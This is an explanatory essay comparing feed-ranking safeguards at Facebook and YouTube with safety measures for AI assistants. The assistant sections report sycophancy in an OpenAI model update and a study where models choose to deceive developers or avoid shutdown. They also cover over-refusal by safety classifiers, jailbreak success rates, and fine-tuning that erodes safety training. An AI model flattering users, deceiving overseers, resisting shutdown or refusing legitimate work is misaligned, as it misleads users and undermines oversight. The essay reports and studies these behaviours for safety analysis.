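Zuckerberg gave no figures for the increase in engagement. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025), a study of 40 US news organisations, offers some indirect support. Low-quality outlets averaged 2,924 reactions per post, compared with 915 for high-quality ones. But these are raw averages, which a few large outlets can dominate, and a low-quality source isn't necessarily close to breaking Facebook's rules.

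### Removing a prediction from the ranking

A demotion leaves the source of a high score in place. Facebook's data scientists also tried removing one such source, a prediction they called downstream MSI. This prediction raised a post's score if people were likely to comment on it or share it as it passed along a chain of reshares. In early tests, reducing its influence on health posts and civic posts (those about politics and public affairs) limited the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for both categories in spring 2020.

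The table applies this change to the four invented posts, without any demotion, and compares it with halving the flagged posts.

| Post | Halve flagged posts | Drop later reshares for civic and health posts | Same, but the classifier misses the rumour | Drop later reshares for all posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election rumour | 1,000 | 190 | 2,000 | 190 |
| Miracle cure | 200 | 170 | 170 | 170 |
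| Friend's holiday photo | 300 | 300 | 300 | 280 |
| Local news report | 250 | 210 | 210 | 210 |

Dropping the reshare prediction removes nearly all of the rumour's score. This requires deciding only that the rumour is about politics, not that it's false. The same change takes 40 points from the local news report, although there is nothing wrong with it.

Like a change to X's weights, this falls between re-ranking and retraining.

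The third column shows the weakness of limiting the change to certain categories. If the classifier doesn't recognise the rumour as civic, the post keeps its full score. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, a leaked proposal from a team working on societal violence, gives this as the reason to extend the change to all content. The civic classifier had poor coverage in many countries Facebook considered at risk, and fact-checking had gaps there too.

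The team proposed a one-month test in most of the highest-priority at-risk countries, excluding the United States. It would compare three measures, each on 1% of users, with a control group of another 1%:

- slowing down posts that were moving quickly along a chain of reshares
- demoting posts that were at least two reshares away from the original
- dropping the downstream prediction for all content

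None of these measures depends on what a post says, and the second is a demotion, so demotions don't always need a content classifier. The team considered such measures easier to defend than judgments about individual posts. It also reported that, in crises such as those in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia, these measures had reached more of the content that might lead to violence than any other measure had.

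A colleague asked whether long reshare chains were also linked to misinformation outside the United States, since the data cited came only from that country. The reply was that inflammatory content had fallen in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia, and that the experiment would provide better evidence. The experiment was well designed for comparing a demotion with a change to the ranking formula, but the leaked document contains only the plan.

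Zuckerberg was reluctant to apply the downstream change widely. In an April 2020 memo, Anna Stepanov, who led the team proposing it, wrote that Zuckerberg was open to testing it but that Facebook wouldn't launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact." That condition was hard to meet because MSI counts comments and reshares. A ranking that stops favouring posts likely to attract them will probably score lower on MSI even if users are no worse off.

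### Measured effects and Facebook's replies

The clearest published result comes from September 2020, when Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. According to the company's data scientists, users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence. Their level of activity didn't change, according to one document.

This is plausible because angry reactions were rare. According to a 2020 document, users left 429 million a week, compared with 11 billion "love" reactions and 63 billion likes. Even if angry and love reactions earned five points each and likes earned one, angry reactions would have made up less than 2% of the total points from all three. Dropping them from the score would hardly affect most posts but could greatly lower the scores of posts that relied on them.

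Facebook also measured its safeguards as a whole by turning them off for some users. Those users saw more misinformation, more low-quality posts and more shocking content. This is direct evidence that the safeguards had an effect, but the published accounts don't give its size. The proposal for at-risk countries similarly describes all three measures as having "proven effects" but gives no figures. It's therefore impossible to tell from this evidence whether demotions or changes to the formula reduced misinformation more for the same loss of engagement.

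Outside evidence is clearer about removing posts than about demoting them. Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues (2023), in *The efficacy of Facebook’s vaccine misinformation policies and architecture*, studied public pages and groups before and after Facebook began removing false claims about Covid vaccines in late 2020. Posts in antivaccine groups fell to 32% of the number expected from earlier trends. Engagement with those groups was 33% higher than expected, though this rise wasn't significantly different from the change in provaccine groups. The researchers think people who wanted the material found it in the pages and groups that remained. A platform that counted only the posts it removed would have judged the policy a success. Demotions could mislead a platform in the same way if people follow links or join groups to find what the feed no longer shows them.

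Facebook defended the 2018 change, and its spokesman Andy Stone denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions. *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, an internal Facebook memo from autumn 2021, acknowledged that users had become more likely to see extreme posts from relatives and old classmates. But it said Facebook had strong tools for removing hateful content and reducing the distribution of problematic posts, and put the prevalence of hate speech at about 0.05%. That figure doesn't cover misinformation or separate the effect of demotions from that of removals.

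By August 2021 the company had moved somewhat closer to its critics' position, announcing wider tests that would put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking, told Hagey and Horwitz that for sensitive subjects the downsides of engagement-based measures outweighed the benefits.

### The failure of 2021–22

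In October 2021 Facebook engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the feed, according to an internal report described in The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022). The feed was failing to demote posts from accounts that fact-checkers had repeatedly caught spreading misinformation, and views of those posts rose by as much as 30% worldwide. The engineers couldn't find the cause. The surge faded after a few weeks, then returned several times until they fixed the problem on March 11, 2022.

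The bug also affected demotions of probable nudity, violence and Russian state media. It dated from 2019 but had no noticeable effect until October 2021. Facebook gave the incident its second-highest level of urgency.

The bug could move harmful posts up the feed without adding anything to their scores, although news reports often described it as promoting them. Without a demotion, a post is ranked by its predicted engagement, so the miracle cure in the invented feed would return to second place.

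Meta disputed how serious the failure was. Its spokesman Joe Osborne told The Verge that the company had detected inconsistencies on five occasions, with "small, temporary increases to internal metrics." He also said the report had "vastly overstated" the bug, according to The Star's *Internal bug promoted problematic content on Facebook*. The Jakarta Post's *Internal bug promoted problematic content on Facebook* (2022) quotes him as saying that the bug affected "only a very small number of views", because most posts aren't eligible for demotion. Carpenter (2022) points out in *Another Facebook mishap proves it’s too big to manage* that Osborne provided no data to support this.

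Both accounts could be right. If the repeat offenders normally received one view in every thousand, a 30% rise would bring them to 1.3 in every thousand. That would barely change the feed as a whole, but it would be a large failure of the system meant to contain those accounts. The internal report also included an estimate that the bug exposed up to half of all feed views to potential "integrity risks." This probably means the bug could have affected the ranking behind those views, since a problem limited to a few accounts couldn't have put harmful posts in half of them.

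We can't tell from the 30% figure how strong the demotions normally were. If they had stopped completely for these accounts, a 30% rise would mean they usually cut views by only 23%. But the failure was intermittent and may have affected only some requests, in which case the normal reduction was larger.

Facebook seems to have monitored the results of its demotions more closely than the demotions themselves, since engineers noticed the problem when misinformation surged, about two years after the bug entered the system. A routine test could send flagged posts through the ranking system and check that each one's score and position fall. This might not have caught the bug while it was dormant, but it could have shown which requests were missing their demotions once the surge began.

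### What Meta withdrew in January 2025

On January 7, 2025, Meta announced that it had chosen to stop demoting much of this content. The changes included replacing fact-checking in the United States with notes written by users (Hendrix, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations*). Fact-checkers' ratings had affected ranking as well as labels, because Meta reduced the future reach of posts that a fact-checker rated false (Indicator, *Zuck chucks fact checkers to cosplay as Elon Musk*).

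Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2025) quotes a report by the newsletter Platformer that Meta also told its ranking teams to stop penalising misinformation. This went further than ending the fact-checkers' contracts, because Meta's own classifiers could have kept finding hoaxes without them. Futurism, also drawing on Platformer, reports that, according to internal documents, those tools reduced the spread of viral misinformation by more than 90%. The figure depends on which posts Meta counted as hoaxes and how far it assumed they would otherwise have spread, but it suggests that the company gave up a measure it believed was working.

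The withdrawal covered more than misinformation. Meta's head of global policy wrote that its systems had demoted too much content on a prediction that it might break the rules. The policy head added that Meta was "in the process of getting rid of most of these demotions" and would require greater confidence for the rest. Zuckerberg described a similar change to the filters that remove posts as a trade-off. According to Grabien's *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Changes to Meta’s Censorship and Misinformation Policies*, he said Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but also act against fewer innocent people.

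To illustrate this trade-off with invented numbers, suppose a classifier flags 1,000 posts for demotion, of which 800 break the rules and 200 don't. With a higher confidence threshold, it flags only 400, of which 380 break the rules. Wrongful demotions fall from 200 to 20, but another 420 harmful posts keep their full reach. People inside Facebook worried about wrongful demotions. *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, lists leaked documents that include a 2021 warning about inaccurate demotions and another about demotions that disproportionately affected posts on Palestine. A platform can also reduce the harm from errors by making demotions weaker when the classifier is less certain.

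To an outsider, the 2021 bug and the 2025 decision could look the same, since false posts reach more people in both cases. In 2021 demotion was still Meta's policy, and engineers worked to restore it, but in 2025 the company changed the policy. Better software tests can help with a bug but not with a management decision. A court could enforce the targets in the housing ads settlement, whereas Meta could withdraw these demotions on its own.

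Facebook had deliberately withdrawn safeguards before, when it relaxed some of its emergency measures after the 2020 US election. According to its internal memo, it did so because of careful analysis and a return to more normal conditions. After the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, it restored measures it had undone and limited the weight on live video to 60. Facebook could remove and restore measures quickly because a layer is easy to change.

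Talaga and colleagues provide early evidence of the effects of the 2025 decision. Between 2021 and 2024, as Meta lowered the ranking of news and political content, reactions to posts by the news organisations in their study fell by 78%. Reactions to low-quality sources fell especially sharply. Reactions to posts by companies such as shops and restaurants rose over the same period, so a general decline in Facebook use doesn't explain the fall. After Meta's reversal, reactions to news rose again, most of all for low-quality sources.

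The data end on February 13, 2025, five weeks after the announcement, and the trend had begun to reverse around the 2024 election. Meta also ended its broader reduction of political content in January 2025. The study therefore can't isolate the effect of withdrawing misinformation demotions. It also counts reactions, not views.

Facebook still demotes some content. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, a lightweight model selects about 500 posts, and "integrity processes" help reduce the distribution of problematic content. Other models then make the predictions used for the final ranking. Meta doesn't specify there which content it demotes or by how much. The listed predictions include whether someone will scroll past a post or click a link, but not whether others will later reshare the post. The list covers only some of the significant predictions, so Facebook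 may still use the resharing prediction.

The changes also differed by country. In January 2025, Meta told Brazil's government that it was ending fact-checking only in the United States "at this time", according to Slashdot's *Meta Says It Isn't Ending Fact-Checks Outside US 'At This Time'*. Meta still bans misinformation that could lead to imminent physical harm. In 2026, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, urged the company not to depend on outside partners to find such posts during crises. In *Oversight Board recommendations*, Meta classes this as work it already does.

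### YouTube's borderline videos

YouTube announced a similar policy in January 2019. It would recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules or could misinform people in harmful ways, such as those promoting fake cures or a flat earth. The policy applied to less than 1% of the videos on YouTube. These videos stayed on the site, and people could still find them by searching or by subscribing to the channels that posted them.

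YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* explains that outside evaluators make the first judgments, using public guidelines. Each video they assess receives up to nine opinions, and some subjects require certified experts, such as doctors for videos about medical treatments. YouTube then trains models on the evaluators' consensus and uses them to review hundreds of thousands of hours of video a day.

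YouTube doesn't explain how the result enters the ranking. It might multiply a video's score, remove the video from the candidates or serve as an input to the recommender. In the January announcement, YouTube says evaluators help train the systems that generate recommendations, which could describe any of these. It's unclear whether the policy works as a re-ranking layer or partly through training.

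In December 2019 YouTube reported that US watch time of borderline content from recommendations had fallen by 70% after more than 30 changes. The figure compares January with a four-week period ending in mid-October, and covers only recommendations from channels the viewer didn't subscribe to. If those recommendations had supplied half of all borderline viewing, and nothing else had changed, total borderline viewing would have fallen by 35%.

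The figure also depends on how YouTube identified borderline videos. Suppose people watch 100 hours of them through recommendations, and YouTube's classifier recognises 60 of those hours. Cutting the 60 to 18 is a 70% fall in the hours it recognises, but the other 40 hours continue, so the total falls by only 42%. YouTube didn't say whether it measured the result with the same models it used to limit the videos. Since it compared two periods without a control group, changes in what people uploaded or wanted to watch could also have affected the result.

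The Washington Post noted that YouTube hadn't released the underlying figures, such as how much time people still spent watching these videos, so outsiders had little to check. Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* explains why independent tests are difficult. Researchers can ask people to donate their viewing histories, but a history combines what YouTube offered with what the person chose. Collecting recommendations automatically has its own problems. The recommender also changes often, so a result may soon be out of date. An outside test can detect a large drop in recommendations of known conspiracy videos, but it can't easily verify a percentage of total watch time without YouTube's data.

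Before 2019, YouTube had also responded to complaints about clickbait by changing its recommender's objective from views to viewer satisfaction. It measures satisfaction with likes, dislikes and surveys, some of which ask viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. This addresses part of the problem Zuckerberg described, because people who regret clicking on something can say so. If the model learns from those answers, misleading titles lose some of their advantage without anyone having to flag them.

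Surveys are less useful when viewers like a harmful video. Someone who believes in a miracle cure may give it five stars, and a model trained on satisfaction would then recommend it to similar people. The harm may appear later or affect someone who never watched. YouTube therefore needs evaluators or another outside source of judgment for these videos, whether it uses that judgment in training or in a later step. Its guide to how YouTube recommends videos lists surveys under "satisfaction" and the reduction of borderline content under "responsibility".

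YouTube still described the borderline policy on its website in June 2025. It doesn't appear to have announced a withdrawal like Meta's since then, so the policy is probably still in force in late 2026. But the 70% figure is for the autumn of 2019, so we can't use it to judge how much difference the policy makes after seven years of changes to the recommender.

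## Applying the comparison to safety measures in AI assistants

Companies that run AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude must also choose between checking a finished model's output and changing the model. An assistant is a language model, which writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Post-training, which uses much less data, then shapes how it answers questions and which requests it refuses.

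### Matching the parts

| Recommender | Assistant | What a change requires |
|---|---|---|
| Re-ranking layer or demotion | Classifier that blocks answers, or a step that picks the best of several answers | New settings or a new classifier |
| Joint objective | Preference training, which makes the kind of answer people prefer more likely | New post-training |
| Pre-processing | Selecting or rewriting the pretraining text | New pretraining |

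The middle row is the weakest match. Preference training is a form of fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. It changes the model's parameters, so an engineer can't remove it by editing a single number. But fine-tuning begins after the model has done most of its learning, like FRAPPÉ's correction to a finished model, whereas a recommender's joint objective usually shapes the model from the start. A developer can return to the pretrained model and fine-tune it differently, and later training can gradually undo the effects of preference training.

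### Why a reward acts like a reweighting

Preference training with reinforcement learning usually has the same objective as the ideal case described for generative recommenders, a reward minus a penalty for departing from the base model:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y\pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here $\pi(y)$ and $\pi_0(y)$ are the new and base models' probabilities of giving answer $y$, and the second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The solution is the same reweighting as before, which *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives for $\beta=1$ and *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) gives in general:

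$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,\exp\big(r(y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best choice, rearrange it to get $r(y)=\beta\log\big(Z\pi^*(y)/\pi_0(y)\big)$ and substitute that into the objective:

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

The first term is fixed. The remaining sum is another divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$.

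Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and the base model flatters the user 90% of the time and gives candid criticism 10% of the time. The reward is 1 for candour and 0 for flattery. With $\beta=0.25$, the formula multiplies the weight on candour by $e^4$, or about 54.6. The weights are then 5.46 for candour and 0.9 for flattery, so the trained model is candid about 86% of the time.

A layer can produce exactly the same result without training. It draws an answer from the base model, always accepts a candid one, accepts a flattering one with probability $e^{-1/\beta}$, and draws again after a rejection.

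| β | Candid answers, by either method | Average draws per answer with the layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.2% | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 45.1% | 4.5 |
| 0.25 | 85.9% | 8.6 |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 10.0 |

The trained model needs one draw per answer. The layer needs up to ten, but it lets the developer change $\beta$ at any time. The equality also assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, which real training only approximates.

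### Answers the base model almost never gives

If the base model is candid only once in a million answers, the formula with $\beta=0.05$ would still make candour 99.8% likely. But a layer that picks the best of 16 answers would have a 0.0016% chance of finding a candid one, and the accept-or-redraw method would need about a million draws per answer. If the base model is never candid, the formula leaves the probability of candour at zero too.

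Retrieval limits a re-ranking rule in the same way. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves a general version of this limit for methods that draw answers from a base model and judge them with an imperfect reward model. How well any such method can do depends on coverage, which is roughly how often the base model already gives the answers that a better model would give.

Drawing more answers also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If one answer in a thousand is a poor one that the judge badly overrates, a batch of a thousand has a 63% chance of containing at least one such answer, and the layer may choose it.

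Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty at first, because it can reward only the answers it samples. But once a candid answer has been sampled, training can make candid answers more likely from then on, so the developer does the search once instead of repeating it for every user. Fine-tuning on candid answers written by people avoids the search.

### What Anthropic's classifiers cost

Anthropic, which makes Claude, uses classifiers to block dangerous answers, such as those about biological and chemical weapons. Its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports results for two versions. The first cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get prohibited answers, from 86% to 4.4%. It also increased computing costs by 23.7% and blocked another 0.38% of harmless requests.

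The second version works in stages, much like a recommender's pipeline. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an intermediate design in which a small classifier checks every exchange and sends about 10% of them to a larger one that uses three times as much compute. If the large classifier uses one unit of compute per exchange, checking 1,000 exchanges takes about 433 units (333 for the first stage and 100 for the second), compared with 1,000 if the large classifier checked them all. False alarms are acceptable in the first stage because a flagged exchange gets a second check rather than a refusal.

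In the final design, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the assistant's model already computes while writing. This reduced the extra computation to about 1%. In a month of traffic, the system refused 500 in every million harmless requests (0.05%) instead of 3,800.

An external classifier reads text, so it can work with any model. The probe lacks this advantage of a separate layer because it reads one model's internal activations. These will be different in the next model, so Anthropic presumably has to retrain the probe each time. A bonus tuned to one recommender's scores has the same weakness.

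Average refusal rates can also hide much higher rates for a few users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general-knowledge test but 26% of those in a much harder science test. A chemist could therefore be refused a quarter of the time while the rate across all traffic stayed below 0.5%. Larger classifiers generally wrongly flagged fewer questions.

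Anthropic accepted a much larger burden of this kind when it launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), almost all biology questions were blocked at launch and answered by a less capable model, Opus 5. Over several weeks, the company rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the new version sent about 85% fewer biology-related requests to Opus 5.

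A separate layer was useful here because Anthropic could release the model before it had a precise biology classifier, then improve the classifier without retraining the model. Waiting would have delayed the release by weeks or months. But the company says only that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests (those that could serve good or harmful ends). It gives no figure for the harmful requests that the classifier misses, so readers can't fully assess the trade-off.

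To discourage coordinated attacks, Anthropic charges for some requests that its biology classifier blocks before Claude has written anything, according to its help page. The page lists biology among the categories with the fewest false positives as of September 2026, but a user whose harmless question triggers the classifier may still pay for it. A safety layer can also work without users knowing. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and agreed to make visible Fable 5's safeguards on developing advanced AI models.

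### How well fine-tuned behaviour lasts

A classifier that reads only the text keeps working if someone fine-tunes the model behind it, but behaviour that came from fine-tuning may not last. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that further training tends to pull a model back towards its pretrained behaviour, which they call elasticity.

Their theory treats a model as a way of compressing text, since a model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits. When a small new dataset disturbs the model, its fit to each older dataset worsens at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size:

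$$\frac{\text{loss of fit to fine-tuning data}}{\text{loss of fit to pretraining data}}\;\sim\;\frac{\text{size of pretraining data}}{\text{size of fine-tuning data}}$$

If the pretraining data are 1,000 times larger than the fine-tuning data, the model's fit to the fine-tuning data worsens roughly 1,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data, ignoring constant factors. The theorem assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, which Ji and colleagues name as its main limitation. It also assumes the model learns all the datasets together, whereas developers train on them one after another.

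The first experiment tested whether a fine-tuned model returns to an earlier state more easily than it moves to a later one. The researchers fine-tuned three Llama models on each of three datasets and saved three successive versions each time. They then trained earlier versions on answers from later ones (forward) and later versions on answers from earlier ones (backward). Backward training gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, but the gaps ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096, and earlier versions may simply write text that is easier to predict.

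In the second experiment, two models were trained on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, such as safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Training on more good examples made the models start out better but deteriorate faster and end up worse. The decline was steep at first and then levelled off, as the theory predicts for a model returning to an earlier state. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining.

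These results make fine-tuning look more like a fixed bonus than a permanent change. However, the largest model tested had only 13 billion parameters. The second experiment also used training meant to produce bad behaviour, so it doesn't show how much safety a model loses when a company trains it on ordinary new data.

### Acting during pretraining

If later training tends to restore what a model learned in pretraining, a developer could try to change what the model learns during pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the pretraining data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They flagged documents with a keyword list, and in one version a classifier checked some of the flagged documents before removal. The filtering used less than 1% of the compute used for training.

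Before any further training, the filtered models did about as well as models protected by circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. Circuit breaking did better on multiple-choice tests, while filtering did better when the model couldn't compare the answer options. Neither method noticeably reduced general ability.

The methods differed in how well they withstood further training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly made circuit breaking ineffective but did not restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models. The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on the missing material, more than ten times as many as the post-training methods could. The first test gave little indication of how each method would hold up, just as seeing a quota and a bonus produce the same list today gives little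 indication of how each will hold up later.

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that appears in its prompt. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, and combining the two generally gave the broadest protection, though it didn't withstand every attack. The tests measured knowledge related to biological threats, not the ability to cause harm.

Filtering can also remove individual tokens instead of whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that this gives a better trade-off and becomes more effective as models grow. The largest models tested had about 7 billion parameters, and a much larger model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

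### When filtering backfires

Removing bad examples works less well when the aim is to change how a model behaves. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of the same web text. After the usual safety fine-tuning, all of the main models refused nearly every harmful request. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on harmless maths problems and tested them again.

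| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered after maths training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text, plus unsafe passages rewritten with explanations | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning tags and a search step that uses them | 8.4% |

Training only on the safest text made the model worse, perhaps because it had never seen what it was supposed to refuse. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, but not for general tendencies such as willingness to comply.

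The method in the last row combines pretraining with a layer. The researchers inserted a warning tag throughout unsafe passages, so the model learned to predict the tag near them. While writing an answer, the system generates several continuations, discards the half most likely to lead to the tag, and keeps the most probable of the rest. The layer depended on what the model had learned in pretraining. When the researchers introduced the tag only during fine-tuning, the model answered about 30% of harmful requests after the maths training.

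Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, found that the best time to start safety measures also depends on whether the search step is used. They introduced the same measures at the beginning of pretraining, after 20% or 60% of it, or not at all, training only on safe text until then. With ordinary text generation, starting after 20% or 60% gave the safest pretrained models, and using only safe text throughout gave the least safe. With the search step, starting at the beginning was best. A developer who chose the timing before adding the search step could therefore choose the wrong time.

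In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether stories and articles about AI influence how a model behaves as an assistant. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and gave them scenarios with an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before post-training.

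| Pretraining data | Questions matched to the added documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added text on badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added text on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The second column is the better test of the added documents, because the researchers had generated thousands of documents for each question in the first column. The fall from 40% to 6% suggests that the effect goes beyond memorised answers, although choosing an option in a test isn't the same as acting on it. Filtering helped here even though the test measures a tendency rather than precise knowledge, so O'Brien and colleagues' distinction can't be the whole explanation.

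After identical post-training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained early on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time on the matched questions, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. But the model trained early on bad examples also did better than the ordinary one, so the effects of early training don't carry over unchanged to the finished assistant.

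Each of these models took about 20,000 hours of computing on a single advanced AI chip, and the largest commercial models need far more. Adding the documents only in the last 10% of pretraining takes less computing and lets a developer revise them without starting again. Tice and colleagues found that this gave most of the benefit. General ability fell by at most 4 percentage points across seven tests.

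### How a new reward weakened an old one

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but the company initially believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

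The reweighting formula shows how this can happen. Take the model that is candid 10% of the time before training, with $\beta=0.1$. Suppose the main reward is 1 for candour, a new reward is 1 for flattery, and two updates each move a fifth of the total weight to the new reward.

| Weight on the main reward | Weight on the new reward | Candid answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 99.96% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 97.8% |
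| 0.6 | 0.4 | 45.1% |

Either update alone causes a drop of about two percentage points, which a test could easily miss, but both together cause a drop of 55 points. OpenAI hasn't published its weights, so these numbers illustrate the mechanism, not the size of the actual change. OneRec also combines several rewards in one model, and a new reward could weaken an old one in the same way.

OpenAI's pre-launch tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new model. That trial relied partly on the same kind of feedback that had probably caused the problem. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and released the model.

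OpenAI used both approaches to repair the model. On Sunday, April 27, it quickly reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation. The next day it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. The problem came from training, so the new instructions could only limit it until OpenAI replaced the model. The company has since said it will treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch.

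### Where assistants differ from recommenders

When a recommender removes an item, the next one in the ranking takes its place. An assistant has no ranked list of other answers, so when an answer is blocked, the system has to refuse, try again or pass the request to a weaker model. To choose among 16 answers, an assistant also has to write all 16, whereas a recommender has already scored hundreds of items before re-ranking begins. Because users see an answer as the model writes it, Anthropic's classifiers have to classify unfinished text.

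The feedback loop is also weaker for assistants, because developers don't have to train on the previous model's output. They can train on web text, answers written by people and synthetic documents, and blocking an answer need not affect any of these. The loop returns when developers train on users' ratings, as OpenAI did.

The two settings differ most in their goals. A small label's exposure can rise or fall by degrees, and a fair average over many lists may be good enough. But one detailed answer to a request for help with a biological weapon could cause a catastrophe, and some users will search for the rare cases in which a safeguard fails. An average refusal rate or a lottery is a poor guide to that risk. Sycophancy is closer to a recommender's problem, because what users approve of now can conflict with what serves them later.

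Like the small label, biologists whose legitimate questions trigger a classifier lose something so that the system can serve another goal. Moving the classifier's threshold would help them only by letting through more requests from everyone. Anthropic has a programme that instead gives life-science professionals access to some Claude models with looser biology safeguards, so the answer to a question can depend on who is asking.
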